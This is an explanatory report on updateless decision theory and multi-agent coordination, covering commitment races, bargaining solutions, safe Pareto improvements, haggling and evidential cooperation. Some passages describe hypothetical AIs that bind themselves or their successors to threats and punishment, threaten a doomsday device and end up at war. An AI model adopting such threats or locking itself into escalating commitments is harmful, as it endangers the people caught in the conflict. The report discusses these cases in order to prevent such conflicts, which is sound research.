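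He also hoped that such commitments would end commitment races, since neither agent binds itself separately. Someone objected that this assumes the problem away, because agents could still race over whether to accept only symmetric commitments.

### Contracts as shared agents

Z doesn't have to resemble A or B. One reply to Ngo suggested a Z that is much smaller than either agent and easier to understand. The agents would sign a contract, which is a computation that each allows to influence part of its behaviour. Since both run the same computation, it can choose one policy for both situations.

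Laws, social norms and moral principles work in roughly this way. A norm against breaking promises governs the same small part of many people's lives. Someone who follows it can predict how others who follow it will behave without knowing much about them.

The commenter described signing in terms of a simple equation. Let C be the contract and let P be the rule by which A lets C affect what it does. By signing, A makes it true that

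A = P(C).

C has to account for P when choosing a policy, because the same output can have different effects depending on which agent uses it. B's copy of C needs this information too, or the two copies may choose different policies. P also gives A some influence over B. If A offers more influence to a contract that benefits it, C can account for this when choosing what B should do.

A contract can set aside a fact that the rest of the agent uses. For instance, Ada can know that she is the giver as long as the contract's choice of policy doesn't depend on this. She can set aside different facts for different partners by signing different contracts. The commenter thought that research on logical updatelessness had gone wrong by asking which facts the whole agent should treat as unknown at a given stage. If only a small part of the agent needs to treat a fact as unknown, the agent loses less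 by setting it aside.

A contract can also be an agent that learns and grows stronger than its makers were when they signed it. Suppose two colonies lose contact, and each sets up a court under the same short founding code. The courts will drift apart if each follows only its own precedents. To stay coordinated, each court has to know enough about the other colony to work out how the other court is developing. The commenter wanted Z to be a contract of this kind that would keep track of its counterpart as both grew.

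The two contracts don't have to be identical. A and B may be too complicated to predict each other, but each may contain a small program designed to coordinate with the other's. For example, FairBots with different code can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A critic in another thread asked how an agent could know that a huge, messy stranger would honour the contract, since otherwise the agent would have wasted its resources. In the critic's example, each of two agents can produce twice as much of what the other wants as of what it wants itself. If the larger amount is worth 1 to the agent that receives it, both agents get 1 when each produces for the other and 0.5 when each produces for itself. An agent that produces for itself while the other keeps the bargain gets 1.5.

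Let q be the probability that the stranger keeps the bargain if this agent does, and let r be the probability that the stranger keeps it if this agent doesn't. Keeping the bargain is worth q to this agent, and breaking it is worth 0.5 + r, so the agent should keep it only if q − r is greater than 0.5. This means the stranger's choice has to depend strongly on the agent's own, and it isn't enough that the stranger will probably keep the bargain.

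A defender of contracts replied that a large agent controls only whether it acts on the result of a small computation, not what the result is. The sum of 23 and 17 is 40 no matter who calculates it or why. The defender added that a contract doesn't need to identify particular partners. It might need only an estimate of how many agents would sign, much as an ordinary contract can take effect once enough people have joined. That estimate should not use any one signatory's private knowledge.

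The critic found this too abstract and asked how it would apply to a specific case, in which Omega is in a region of the universe that is forever out of reach. Omega will give a million dollars to charity if you burn 1,000 dollars, and only 1,000 otherwise. The defender answered that the fact about Omega, together with your knowledge of it, serves as the contract, under which you should burn the money. But the defender admitted that talk of contracts doesn't help much here.

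The defender's reply explains how the agents could settle on one policy, but it doesn't show that a stranger would give the contract any influence, and the critic's example requires good evidence on that point. Another participant in Ngo's thread, who credited a similar idea to Vladimir Nesov, thought it might help agents that were already "sufficiently nice" but wouldn't solve the general problem. The answer was that contracts aren't meant to depend on niceness, and that a theory of coordination should explain how agents come to sign them, but nobody in the thread supplied one.

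### Agents with different goals

Agents that want exactly the same thing can set aside who they are without weighing their interests against each other. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a forum post, points out that players who all have the same utility function get the highest possible expected utility when they all use UDT. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

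One of the post's examples is Psy-Kosh's problem. An organiser tosses a fair coin to decide whether one or nine of ten people will be "deciders". All ten want a charity to get as much money as possible. If the deciders all say "nay", the charity gets 700 dollars. If they all say "yea", it gets 1,000 dollars when there are nine deciders and 100 when there is one. Before the toss, "yea" is worth 550 dollars on average, so "nay" is better. But someone who learns that they are a decider now thinks there is a 90 percent chance that there are nine, which makes "yea" seem worth 910 dollars. If every decider reasons like this, the charity gets 150 dollars less on average than if they all say "nay". The deciders can avoid this loss by setting aside the knowledge that they are deciders.

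The post concludes that a player can use UDT in such games without assuming that the others do. This is slightly overstated, because a player's equilibrium strategy is only guaranteed to be best if the others play their parts. If a decider expects the other deciders to say "yea" regardless, its best answer may change. The post notes that its result doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players assign different utilities to the same outcome.

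When A and B have different goals, an agent that forgets whether it is A or B also forgets which goals are its own. It could treat itself as equally likely to be either and average their utilities. But utilities have no natural common scale. Multiplying all of B's utilities by ten doesn't change what B wants, but it shifts the average in B's favour.

Even with an agreed scale, averaging may not produce a fair result. A passage preserved in Ngo's *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies* argues that if Alice and Bob merge into one expected utility maximiser, they can't build fairness into it by taking a weighted average of their interests. Suppose their options are:

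| Option | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's favourite | 10 | 0 |
| Bob's favourite | 0 | 10 |
| A compromise | 4 | 4 |

If Alice's utility has weight w and Bob's has weight 1 − w, the three options have weighted averages of 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weighting selects the compromise. According to the passage, Alice and Bob do best by tossing a coin between their favourites, which gives each of them 5 on average, more than the compromise offers. But with equal weights, the coin toss has the same weighted average as giving Alice her favourite. Ngo has since rewritten the passage, and told a critic that he had been "a bit lazy" in how he phrased it.

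The coin toss would rank first by the product of gains, which Demski used for bargains between possible selves. If both agents get nothing without a deal, the coin toss scores 5 × 5 = 25, the compromise scores 16, and each favourite scores 0. Rescaling either agent's utilities doesn't change this ranking. But Z then has to know what each agent would get without a deal, which may be one of the facts they had meant to set aside.

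Suppose A could get 6 alone, B could get 1 alone, and together they could get 10 to divide. If Z doesn't know what they could get alone, it might give each of them 5, and A would lose by joining. If Z does know, it can give each that amount plus half of the extra 3, so A gets 7.5 and B gets 2.5. Agents that are free to refuse have no reason to join a plan that leaves them worse off, so for voluntary coordination Z should usually know what each agent could get alone. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people choosing principles of justice should set aside their strengths and everything else about their place in society. That may be a good test of fairness, but it doesn't ensure that every agent gains by joining.

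An agent's own goals might carry little weight when it coordinates with a very large number of others. A reader of *Acausal normalcy* drew this conclusion from evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent in a large enough universe should cooperate with distant agents whose choices correlate with its own. The reader argued that there is one best compromise between everyone's values, so an agent should treat its own values as one sample from a vast population and act on its best estimate of how values and resources are distributed across the universe. Such an agent could easily set aside which goals are its own, but estimating everyone else's would be much harder.

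### Leaving a coalition

Versions of a single agent can also develop different goals. One commenter considered an agent that learns its goal from its surroundings, such as an AI that has to find out what people want before it can serve them. Two versions of this agent that have learned different things may want different things. The less informed version they have in common has to find a policy that both can accept, as it would for A and B.

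The commenter suggested treating the versions of an agent that follow its less informed version as a coalition. A version leaves the coalition when it acts on its own knowledge and goals instead. This would put a natural limit on updatelessness, because a version would set facts aside only while it remained in the coalition.

The rule for leaving must be one the other members could accept in advance. If members could leave once they were picked to pay, the plan would be like fire insurance that refunded customers' premiums after any year without a fire. But Ada and Ben can agree to leave when the stakes are too high, as long as the rule doesn't depend on who has to pay.

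Suppose Ada and Ben face a new toss every day. On 99 days in a hundred, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, as usual. On the remaining, high-stakes day, the giver loses 50 and the receiver gains 60. Each can see what kind of day it is. If they always give, each gains an average of 1 on an ordinary day and 5 on a high-stakes day, or 1.04 per day overall. If they give only on ordinary days, each still averages 0.99 per day, and neither ever loses more than 1 in a day. They avoid the largest losses by giving up less than 5 percent of the benefit. Both can foresee exactly when the other won't follow the plan, so the exception doesn't disturb their coordination on ordinary days.

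### Which partners are worth including?

Each new partner can bring a benefit but may require an agent to set more facts aside. As an illustration made up for this report, suppose an agent loses 0.01 in utility for every situation it has to plan for. Setting aside n yes-or-no facts means planning for 2ⁿ situations, so the agent loses 0.01 × 2ⁿ.

Coordinating with a close copy is worth 1 to the agent and requires it to set aside one fact. Coordinating with a more distant partner is worth another 0.2 and requires five more:

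| Partners included | Facts set aside | Situations | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| The copy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| The copy and the distant partner | 6 | 64 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The agent should include the copy but leave out the distant partner, because including the partner would add 0.2 to the benefit and 0.62 to the loss. If including the partner added more than 0.62 to the benefit, the agent should include both.

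Judging partners one at a time can be misleading when coordinating with each of them requires setting aside the same facts. Suppose there are four distant partners, each worth 0.2, and the agent could coordinate with all of them by setting aside the same five facts. Together with the copy they are worth 1.8, and the loss from setting facts aside is still 0.64. The net benefit is 1.16, compared with 0.98 from the copy alone, although none of the four would be worth including without the others.

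If partners require *different* facts, the agent can do much better by making a separate plan with each. Suppose it has ten partners, each worth 0.2 and each requiring one fact that matters to nobody else. A single plan has to cover 1,024 situations and costs 10.24, far more than the total benefit of 2. Ten separate plans cover only two situations each and cost 0.20 in total, for a net benefit of 1.8. Separate plans work only if what the agent does for one partner doesn't affect its dealings with the others.

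A rougher plan may also make a distant partner worth including. Suppose the agent and the distant partner could both follow an obvious rule that captures half the benefit, 0.1, but requires the agent to set aside only two facts. If the agent made this a separate plan, it would lose 0.04 by setting aside those facts, so the plan would add 0.06 to what it gains from its copy. The full plan would leave the agent worse off even if made separately, because it would lose 0.32 by setting aside five facts for a benefit of 0.2.

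## What happens when agents choose different scopes or only partly resemble each other?

Ada and Ben each gain 1 on average if both set aside who the giver is, but each has to choose a scope without hearing what the other has chosen. Suppose Ada sets the coin's result aside and Ben doesn't. When the coin picks Ada, she pays 1 and Ben gets 3. When it picks Ben, he keeps his money. The table gives their average gains, with Ada's first:

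| | Ben sets it aside | Ben uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ada sets it aside | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Ada uses it | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players choose scopes instead of actions. Exact copies choose the same scope and get 1 each. If Ada isn't sure that Ben is a copy, her decision depends on the probability s that he is. Suppose that if Ben isn't a copy, his choice has nothing to do with hers. Setting the result aside then gains her 1 if he is a copy and loses her 0.5 on average if he isn't, so it is worth doing if s > 0.5 × (1 − s), or s > 1/3.

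If Ada gets this wrong, she loses half a unit. Mismatched scopes can cause much larger losses when each agent wants the other to give way.

### Commitment races

The game of Chicken shows the problem. Unlike the earlier version, this one rewards a driver who goes straight while the other swerves:

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

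In a game of Chicken, a driver who watches the other and then picks the best reply will swerve if the other has already thrown away their steering wheel. A driver who throws away the wheel before looking makes a choice that can't depend on anything they later learn about the other driver. A driver who does this alone wins, but if both do it, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how agents can get drawn into this. The agents he has in mind judge their options only by expected consequences and don't care how those options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat even if the threat was unfair, and it makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in. It therefore wants to commit before the others do. The order depends on how much each agent has learned about the others when it commits, not on clock time, so an agent can lose the race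 just by thinking, if its thoughts reveal what another agent has committed to. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it early, when they still know little about game theory or each other.

Suppose that with probability p the other driver will yield to a commitment, and that otherwise they have already committed to going straight.

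- Committing is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10.
- Waiting is worth p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−1) = p − 1.

Committing is better only if p is above 0.9. A driver who puts p at 0.95 expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting. If two such drivers meet, both commit and each gets −10.

Both drivers calculated correctly, but each started from a prior that was too optimistic about the other. If everyone knew how many drivers had committed, the race to commit would be self-limiting, because waiting is better once more than one driver in ten commits. At exactly one in ten, both options are worth −0.1 and one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash. But a driver who wants to commit before learning about the others can't wait to find out how many have committed.

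A driver who suspects that the other one reasons the same way has a strong reason to wait. Let s again be the chance that the other driver is a copy, who will commit if this one does, and keep p at 0.95 for everyone else. Compared with waiting, committing gains 0.5 against the others and loses 10 against a copy, so it is better only if 0.5 × (1 − s) is greater than 10s. A 5 percent chance of meeting a copy is therefore enough to make waiting the better choice.

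Two agents can also end up in a conflict that neither wanted. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

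The two solutions can differ a lot. Suppose two farmers have to divide 20 barrels of water and get nothing if they can't agree. Nadia can use all 20, but Omar can use only 10. The Nash solution gives them 10 each, since that maximises the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two thirds of what they could use, which is 13⅓ barrels for Nadia and 6⅔ for Omar. If Nadia considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky division fair, Omar considers the Nash division fair, and each has sworn to fight for their own choice, their demands add up to 23⅓ barrels.

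Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. But he recalls that when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he had no way to bind himself to that.

### Will more capable agents avoid the crash?

Soto expects capable agents to have this problem too. In the comments under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he argues that agents with different priors may adopt very different policies and fail to coordinate, as the farmers do because their ideas of fairness differ. He has found no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would end up with compatible beliefs.

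According to Soto, Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to coordinate because they would be clever enough to reach a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, one in which no agent could do better without another doing worse. Yudkowsky has said that he developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who knew each other well would be stuck with mutual defection. He also doubts that such beings would be stuck in races where whoever commits first gets nearly everything.

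Yudkowsky illustrates this with a game in which one player demands a share of 10 dollars, and both get nothing if the other refuses. He thinks 5 dollars is fair. If someone demands 6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars and gains nothing by asking for more. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help them either.

The policy also limits the damage when the players sincerely disagree about what is fair. If the first player believes that keeping 6 dollars is fair, the two lose about a sixth of the money on average, far less than they would lose by fighting over the split. Yudkowsky gets about 3.33 dollars on average, instead of the 4 he would get by always accepting.

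But the policy deters only players who take it into account. A commenter objected that someone may have committed to demanding 6 before considering how others would respond, fearing that thinking about it would lose them bargaining power. Dai was also less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

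A similar proposal is to reward agents whose willingness to cooperate is easy to verify. Each agent first looks for a joint plan that both consider fair. If that fails because the other has committed to going straight, the agent goes straight too with some probability x, so that the other regrets the commitment. The committed driver then expects

(1 − x) × 1 + x × (−10) = 1 − 11x,

which is worse than the 0 they would get from both swerving if x is above 1/11. With x at 10 percent, the committed driver expects −0.1 and the punishing driver −1.9, compared with −1 for simply swerving. Soto asked why an agent would still want to go straight once it had learned of the other's commitment. He also pointed out that the other might go a step further and punish anyone whose idea of fairness isn't close enough to its own. Agents would need compatible ideas of fairness before the rewards could work.

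Kokotajlo suggests controlling the order in which an agent learns things. It could commit to studying commitment races and bargaining first, and to not thinking about what particular rivals might do until it has a good bargaining policy. This order makes sense because general game theory is useful against any opponent, while knowing that a rival has committed is what makes a driver swerve in a game of Chicken. The two kinds of knowledge may be hard to separate, though, because, as Soto notes, even thinking about basic incentives can show an agent what its rival is likely to do.

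*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, is more optimistic. It argues that agents which refuse all negotiation have no power in acausal trade. On its account, such an agent is either stupid, like a rock, or was created by a more intelligent agent that committed first, in which case others would deal with the creator. But the creator can also commit too early.

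Soto replies to this kind of optimism that more intelligent agents get better at coordinating, but also at tricking each other to get a slightly larger share. Coordination becomes easier only if the first ability grows faster than the second. Soto's position depends on this comparison as much as Yudkowsky's does, and nobody has measured how fast either ability grows. Still, Soto thinks most reasoning about other agents is probably safe.

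### Making conflict less costly

If agents can't be sure of agreeing, they can still try to make disagreement less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, published a research agenda in 2026 on *safe Pareto improvements*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. They don't have to agree on a fair division of what they are bargaining over.

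In the agenda's example, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. Neither can check what the other has done until some time later, so both may bind their successors before either finds out. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if it conflicts with the other's. But each may fear that a rival that knew of this promise would exploit it by demanding more, so each may prefer an unconditional commitment.

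One remedy is a *renegotiation program*. Suppose one agent is programmed to demand half, and the other to demand 80 percent and set off a doomsday device if the first doesn't give in. With renegotiation programs, each agent still makes its original demand, but if the demands conflict and both programs include the same less destructive fallback, the agents switch to it. In CLR's example, each agent then tries to seize power, but neither uses the device.

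A *surrogate goal* gives a threatener something less harmful to threaten. For example, an agent might start to care about a worthless statue and give in to threats against the statue exactly as often as to threats against its home. If a blackmailer finds the statue slightly easier to destroy, they will threaten that instead. The blackmailer gains as much as before if the agent gives in, but if the agent refuses, it loses only the statue.

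Both remedies require the agents to bargain as if conflict were still as costly as before. To see why, suppose the two drivers pad their cars so that a crash costs each of them 3 instead of 10. If they take the padding into account, committing beats waiting whenever p is above two thirds, since

p − 3(1 − p) > −(1 − p) when p > 2/3.

More drivers then commit, until a third of them do. At that point waiting and committing are both worth −0.33, compared with −0.10 when a crash was worth −10, so the padding has made every driver worse off on average.

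CLR treats this as an open problem. An agent may refuse to join a safe Pareto improvement unless it can be sure the other agent hasn't raised its demands in anticipation, and researchers haven't settled how it would check this. The agents also have to pick the same improvement. According to CLR's agenda, Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, agents will each choose to take part and none will end up worse off than if it had given in completely. CLR wants to relax or better understand some of those conditions.

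CLR says surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. It expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that an AI or its developers could rule them out by mistake. For instance, a strict ban on an AI changing its own values would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal.

### A few defectors among many cooperators

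Agents that would cooperate with their copies face a different problem when they can't tell which agents are copies. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai considers a few causal reasoners living among many updateless agents. Random pairs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which kind of partner they have. The payoffs are the same as in the game between copies, so a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.

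Suppose the updateless agents make up 90 percent of a large population and all cooperate, while the causal reasoners all defect. The average results are:

- Defectors: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.
- Cooperators: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

The cooperators have still made the right choice as a group. Since they all reason alike, if one defected, they all would, and then everyone would get 1. If they make up a share c of the population, each of them gets 2c by cooperating, which is more than 1 as long as they are in the majority. But a causal reasoner who became updateless would get about 1.8 instead of 2.8.

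Given this result, Dai finds it unclear in what sense updateless decision theory is an improvement, since a causal reasoner seems to have a good reason not to adopt it. The result also weakens the argument that agents would choose an updateless theory for themselves. They would choose one in counterfactual mugging, but here each agent does better if everyone else is updateless and it is not.

One commenter thought this problem was not specific to updateless agents. On this view, anyone benefits when others believe their choices are linked to his and he knows they aren't, just as anyone benefits from being able to cheat undetected. The defectors' lead in this example does depend on going undetected. Suppose the cooperators recognise each defector with probability d and defect against those they recognise, without ever mistaking a cooperator for a defector. The defectors' average falls to 2.8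 − 1.8d and the cooperators' average rises to 1.8 + 0.1d, so the defectors lose their lead once d is above about 53 percent.

Others suggested that the updateless agents could all defect to discourage anyone from creating causal reasoners. That would lower each cooperator's payoff by 0.8 and each defector's by 1.8. It might deter a designer deciding which sort of agent to build, but it wouldn't stop causal reasoners from arising by random mutation.

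The threat might still be worthwhile if success lets the defectors multiply. Suppose each group grows in proportion to its average payoff. The cooperators' share then falls from 90 percent to 85, 78, 69, 56 and 41 percent over five generations, at which point they would do better to defect. So hidden defectors can destroy cooperation in the long run even if the cooperators choose correctly in each generation.

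### Haggling towards agreement

In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the theory of learning agents, suggested an answer to Dai's problem. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that may have no hypothesis that fully describes the world. Each hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified, and the agent judges a policy by what it can guarantee under that hypothesis. This suits agents that face others as complicated as themselves, because they can't predict each other in every detail.

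In what Kosoy calls infra-Bayesian haggling, agents play the same game many times. Each starts with its most optimistic hypothesis, holds out for the payoff that would be possible under that hypothesis, and lowers its demands when it doesn't get it. Once a group of agents can guarantee all its members what they are asking for, they fix their strategies, while the rest keep lowering their demands.

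With the payoffs above, two agents both start by demanding 3. If they lower their demands at the same pace, they meet at 2 each and cooperate in every round. If one is slower, it may settle for an average of 2.4 by defecting in 40 percent of rounds, while the faster one always cooperates and gets 1.2. The faster one won't accept less than 1, which it can guarantee by defecting. If its demand falls to 1 while the slower one still wants more than 2.5, no deal satisfies both, and they defect against each other.

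For a three-player version of Dai's problem, Kosoy predicts:

| How the agents lower their demands | Result |
|---|---|
| All three are identical | All cooperate |
| Two keep the same pace and the third is much slower | The two may cooperate while the third defects |
| Each has a very different pace | All may defect |

She first claimed that haggling always leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome, but realised while answering Dai's questions that some of her claims were wrong. On her corrected account, two players reach such an outcome if they take about the same time to come down from their highest demands to what they can guarantee alone. With more than two players, even identical agents can fail to reach one in some games, because several different coalitions could form.

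*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a 2024 post that expands on a draft of hers, also claims that two-player games usually, but not always, end well. It presents the idea as a direction for research. Because the argument concerns repeated games, it applies less directly to agents that meet once or never.

Kosoy doesn't think the dependence on pace is a flaw. Any sensible agent playing Chicken swerves when a rock is rolling straight at it. If an ideal decision theory gave a single answer in every game, two agents following it would have to do equally well against each other in Chicken, so each would do worse than the rock does against a sensible agent. No theory can therefore beat every alternative against every opponent.

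Kosoy argues that the causal reasoner in Dai's puzzle could switch to haggling without losing anything if it lowered its demands slowly enough to keep its advantage. But if all the agents can choose how fast to lower their demands, she expects something like a game of Chicken again, with slow haggling equivalent to driving straight. Haggling shows how similar agents can reach a good outcome without agreeing beforehand, but they still need a reason to be similar. Dai still considered most of his problems wide open. He said he would find it unsatisfying if an agent's choice of prior were arbitrary, and Kosoy replied that no prior does best in every universe.

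### How can an agent tell how alike it and another are?

UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code to work out which other choices depend on the same computation. People can't do this, which Dai lists as another open problem. Kosoy suggests that people may have something like unconscious access to their code, in the form of an intuition about which minds count as themselves.

An agent can't tell how strongly its choice is linked to other players' choices just by observing how often they cooperate. In Dai's mixed population, updateless agents and causal reasoners can both observe that 90 percent of players cooperate. But an updateless agent's choice is linked to the choices of 90 percent of the players, whereas a causal reasoner's is linked only to those of the other causal reasoners. As with contracts between strangers, the right choice depends on how much more likely the partner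 is to cooperate if the agent does, and the agent never sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

Agents can therefore disagree about a correlation without any observation to prove one of them wrong. Soto considers two agents, A and B, that have formed a coalition and want a third agent, C, to do something for them. They wonder whether acting in a certain way would be evidence that C will do it. Suppose each gains 10 if C helps and loses 1 by acting. A thinks their acting raises the chance of C's help from 30 to 70 percent, so it expects to gain 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. B thinks it raises the chance only from 65 to 70 percent, so it expects to lose 0.5. If they act and C helps, the result doesn't favour either view, because both gave it a 70 percent chance.

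Soto suggests that A and B combine their methods of learning about logical facts. If both use logical inductors, they could exchange only their conclusions, which takes little computation, or merge the inductors more fully, which takes a lot but lets each benefit from more of what the other has worked out. Combining their methods gives them a shared estimate but doesn't prove it correct. It also requires them to communicate, so they can't use it to find out how closely their choices are linked to those of a stranger they can't contact.

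An agent may not need a precise estimate. Suppose as before that the other agent is either a copy or someone whose choice is unrelated. The chance of a copy that justifies cooperating varies widely between the games:

| Game | The cooperative choice | Worth making if the chance of a copy is above |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken, if 95 percent of other drivers would yield | Don't commit | About 5 percent |
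| Ada and Ben's gift | Set aside who the giver is | 33 percent |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 | Cooperate | 50 percent |

A vague suspicion that the other driver reasons the same way is enough to prevent a crash, but not to justify cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hofstadter's lottery is a reason not to overestimate the chance that people reason alike, since thousands of readers considered the same puzzle and sent in very different answers.

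### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

The case for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) also depends on such correlations. Caspar Oesterheld has argued that even weak ones could matter if the universe is very large. If we decide to help distant agents achieve what they value, that is evidence that some of them will decide to do the same, and what they do may be good by our values. Unlike most proposals for acausal trade, ECL doesn't require agents to simulate each other or respond to each other's offers.

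Oesterheld uses a box of a million balls to explain why small correlations can add up. If each ball independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue balls. Similarly, an agent with an independent one in 1,000 chance of influencing each of a million others can be nearly sure that it influences about 1,000 of them. This reasoning fails if the chances aren't independent, because the agent may then have a one in 1,000 chance of influencing all of them and otherwise influence none.

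A large total influence doesn't by itself make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of what it values to benefit N others, and that they face the same choice. If each cooperative act produces a benefit of 2 to be split equally among N recipients, the agent gets 2/N from each one that cooperates. If its own cooperation raises each of the others' chance of cooperating by e, it expects to gain

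N × e × 2/N = 2e.

The number of agents cancels out, and cooperating is worthwhile only if e is above one half. If one act can instead benefit all N recipients by 2 each, the agent expects to gain 2eN, which is 2,000 with a million others and e at one in 1,000. So in this simple model, weak correlations justify cooperation only when a single act serves many different values.

Agents' options may differ so much that they can't tell which acts would count as cooperating. Johannes Treutlein has modelled how they might settle on a compromise. Defenders of ECL suggest that each agent commit to benefiting the combined values of all the agents it cooperates with. The correlation would then be between their decisions to make this general commitment, and each could carry it out in its own way. Some unpublished work reportedly argues that agents' options differ too much for ECL to matter in practice.

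Because agents know different things, one agent's choice may be evidence about another's but not the other way round. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. Alice does better to help Charlie than Bob. If all three follow the rule "help the one whose choice is evidence about yours", Alice helps Charlie and Bob helps Alice. Her following the rule makes it more likely that Bob follows it too.

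Learning can also break a correlation. If a distant superintelligence already knows everything humans have done, its choice no longer gives it evidence about theirs, so it has no reason of this kind to help them. An updateless superintelligence might still help, because it could choose its policy without conditioning on what it knows about humans. People who want to benefit from ECL likewise have to decide how much to learn about other civilisations before they commit to cooperating with them.
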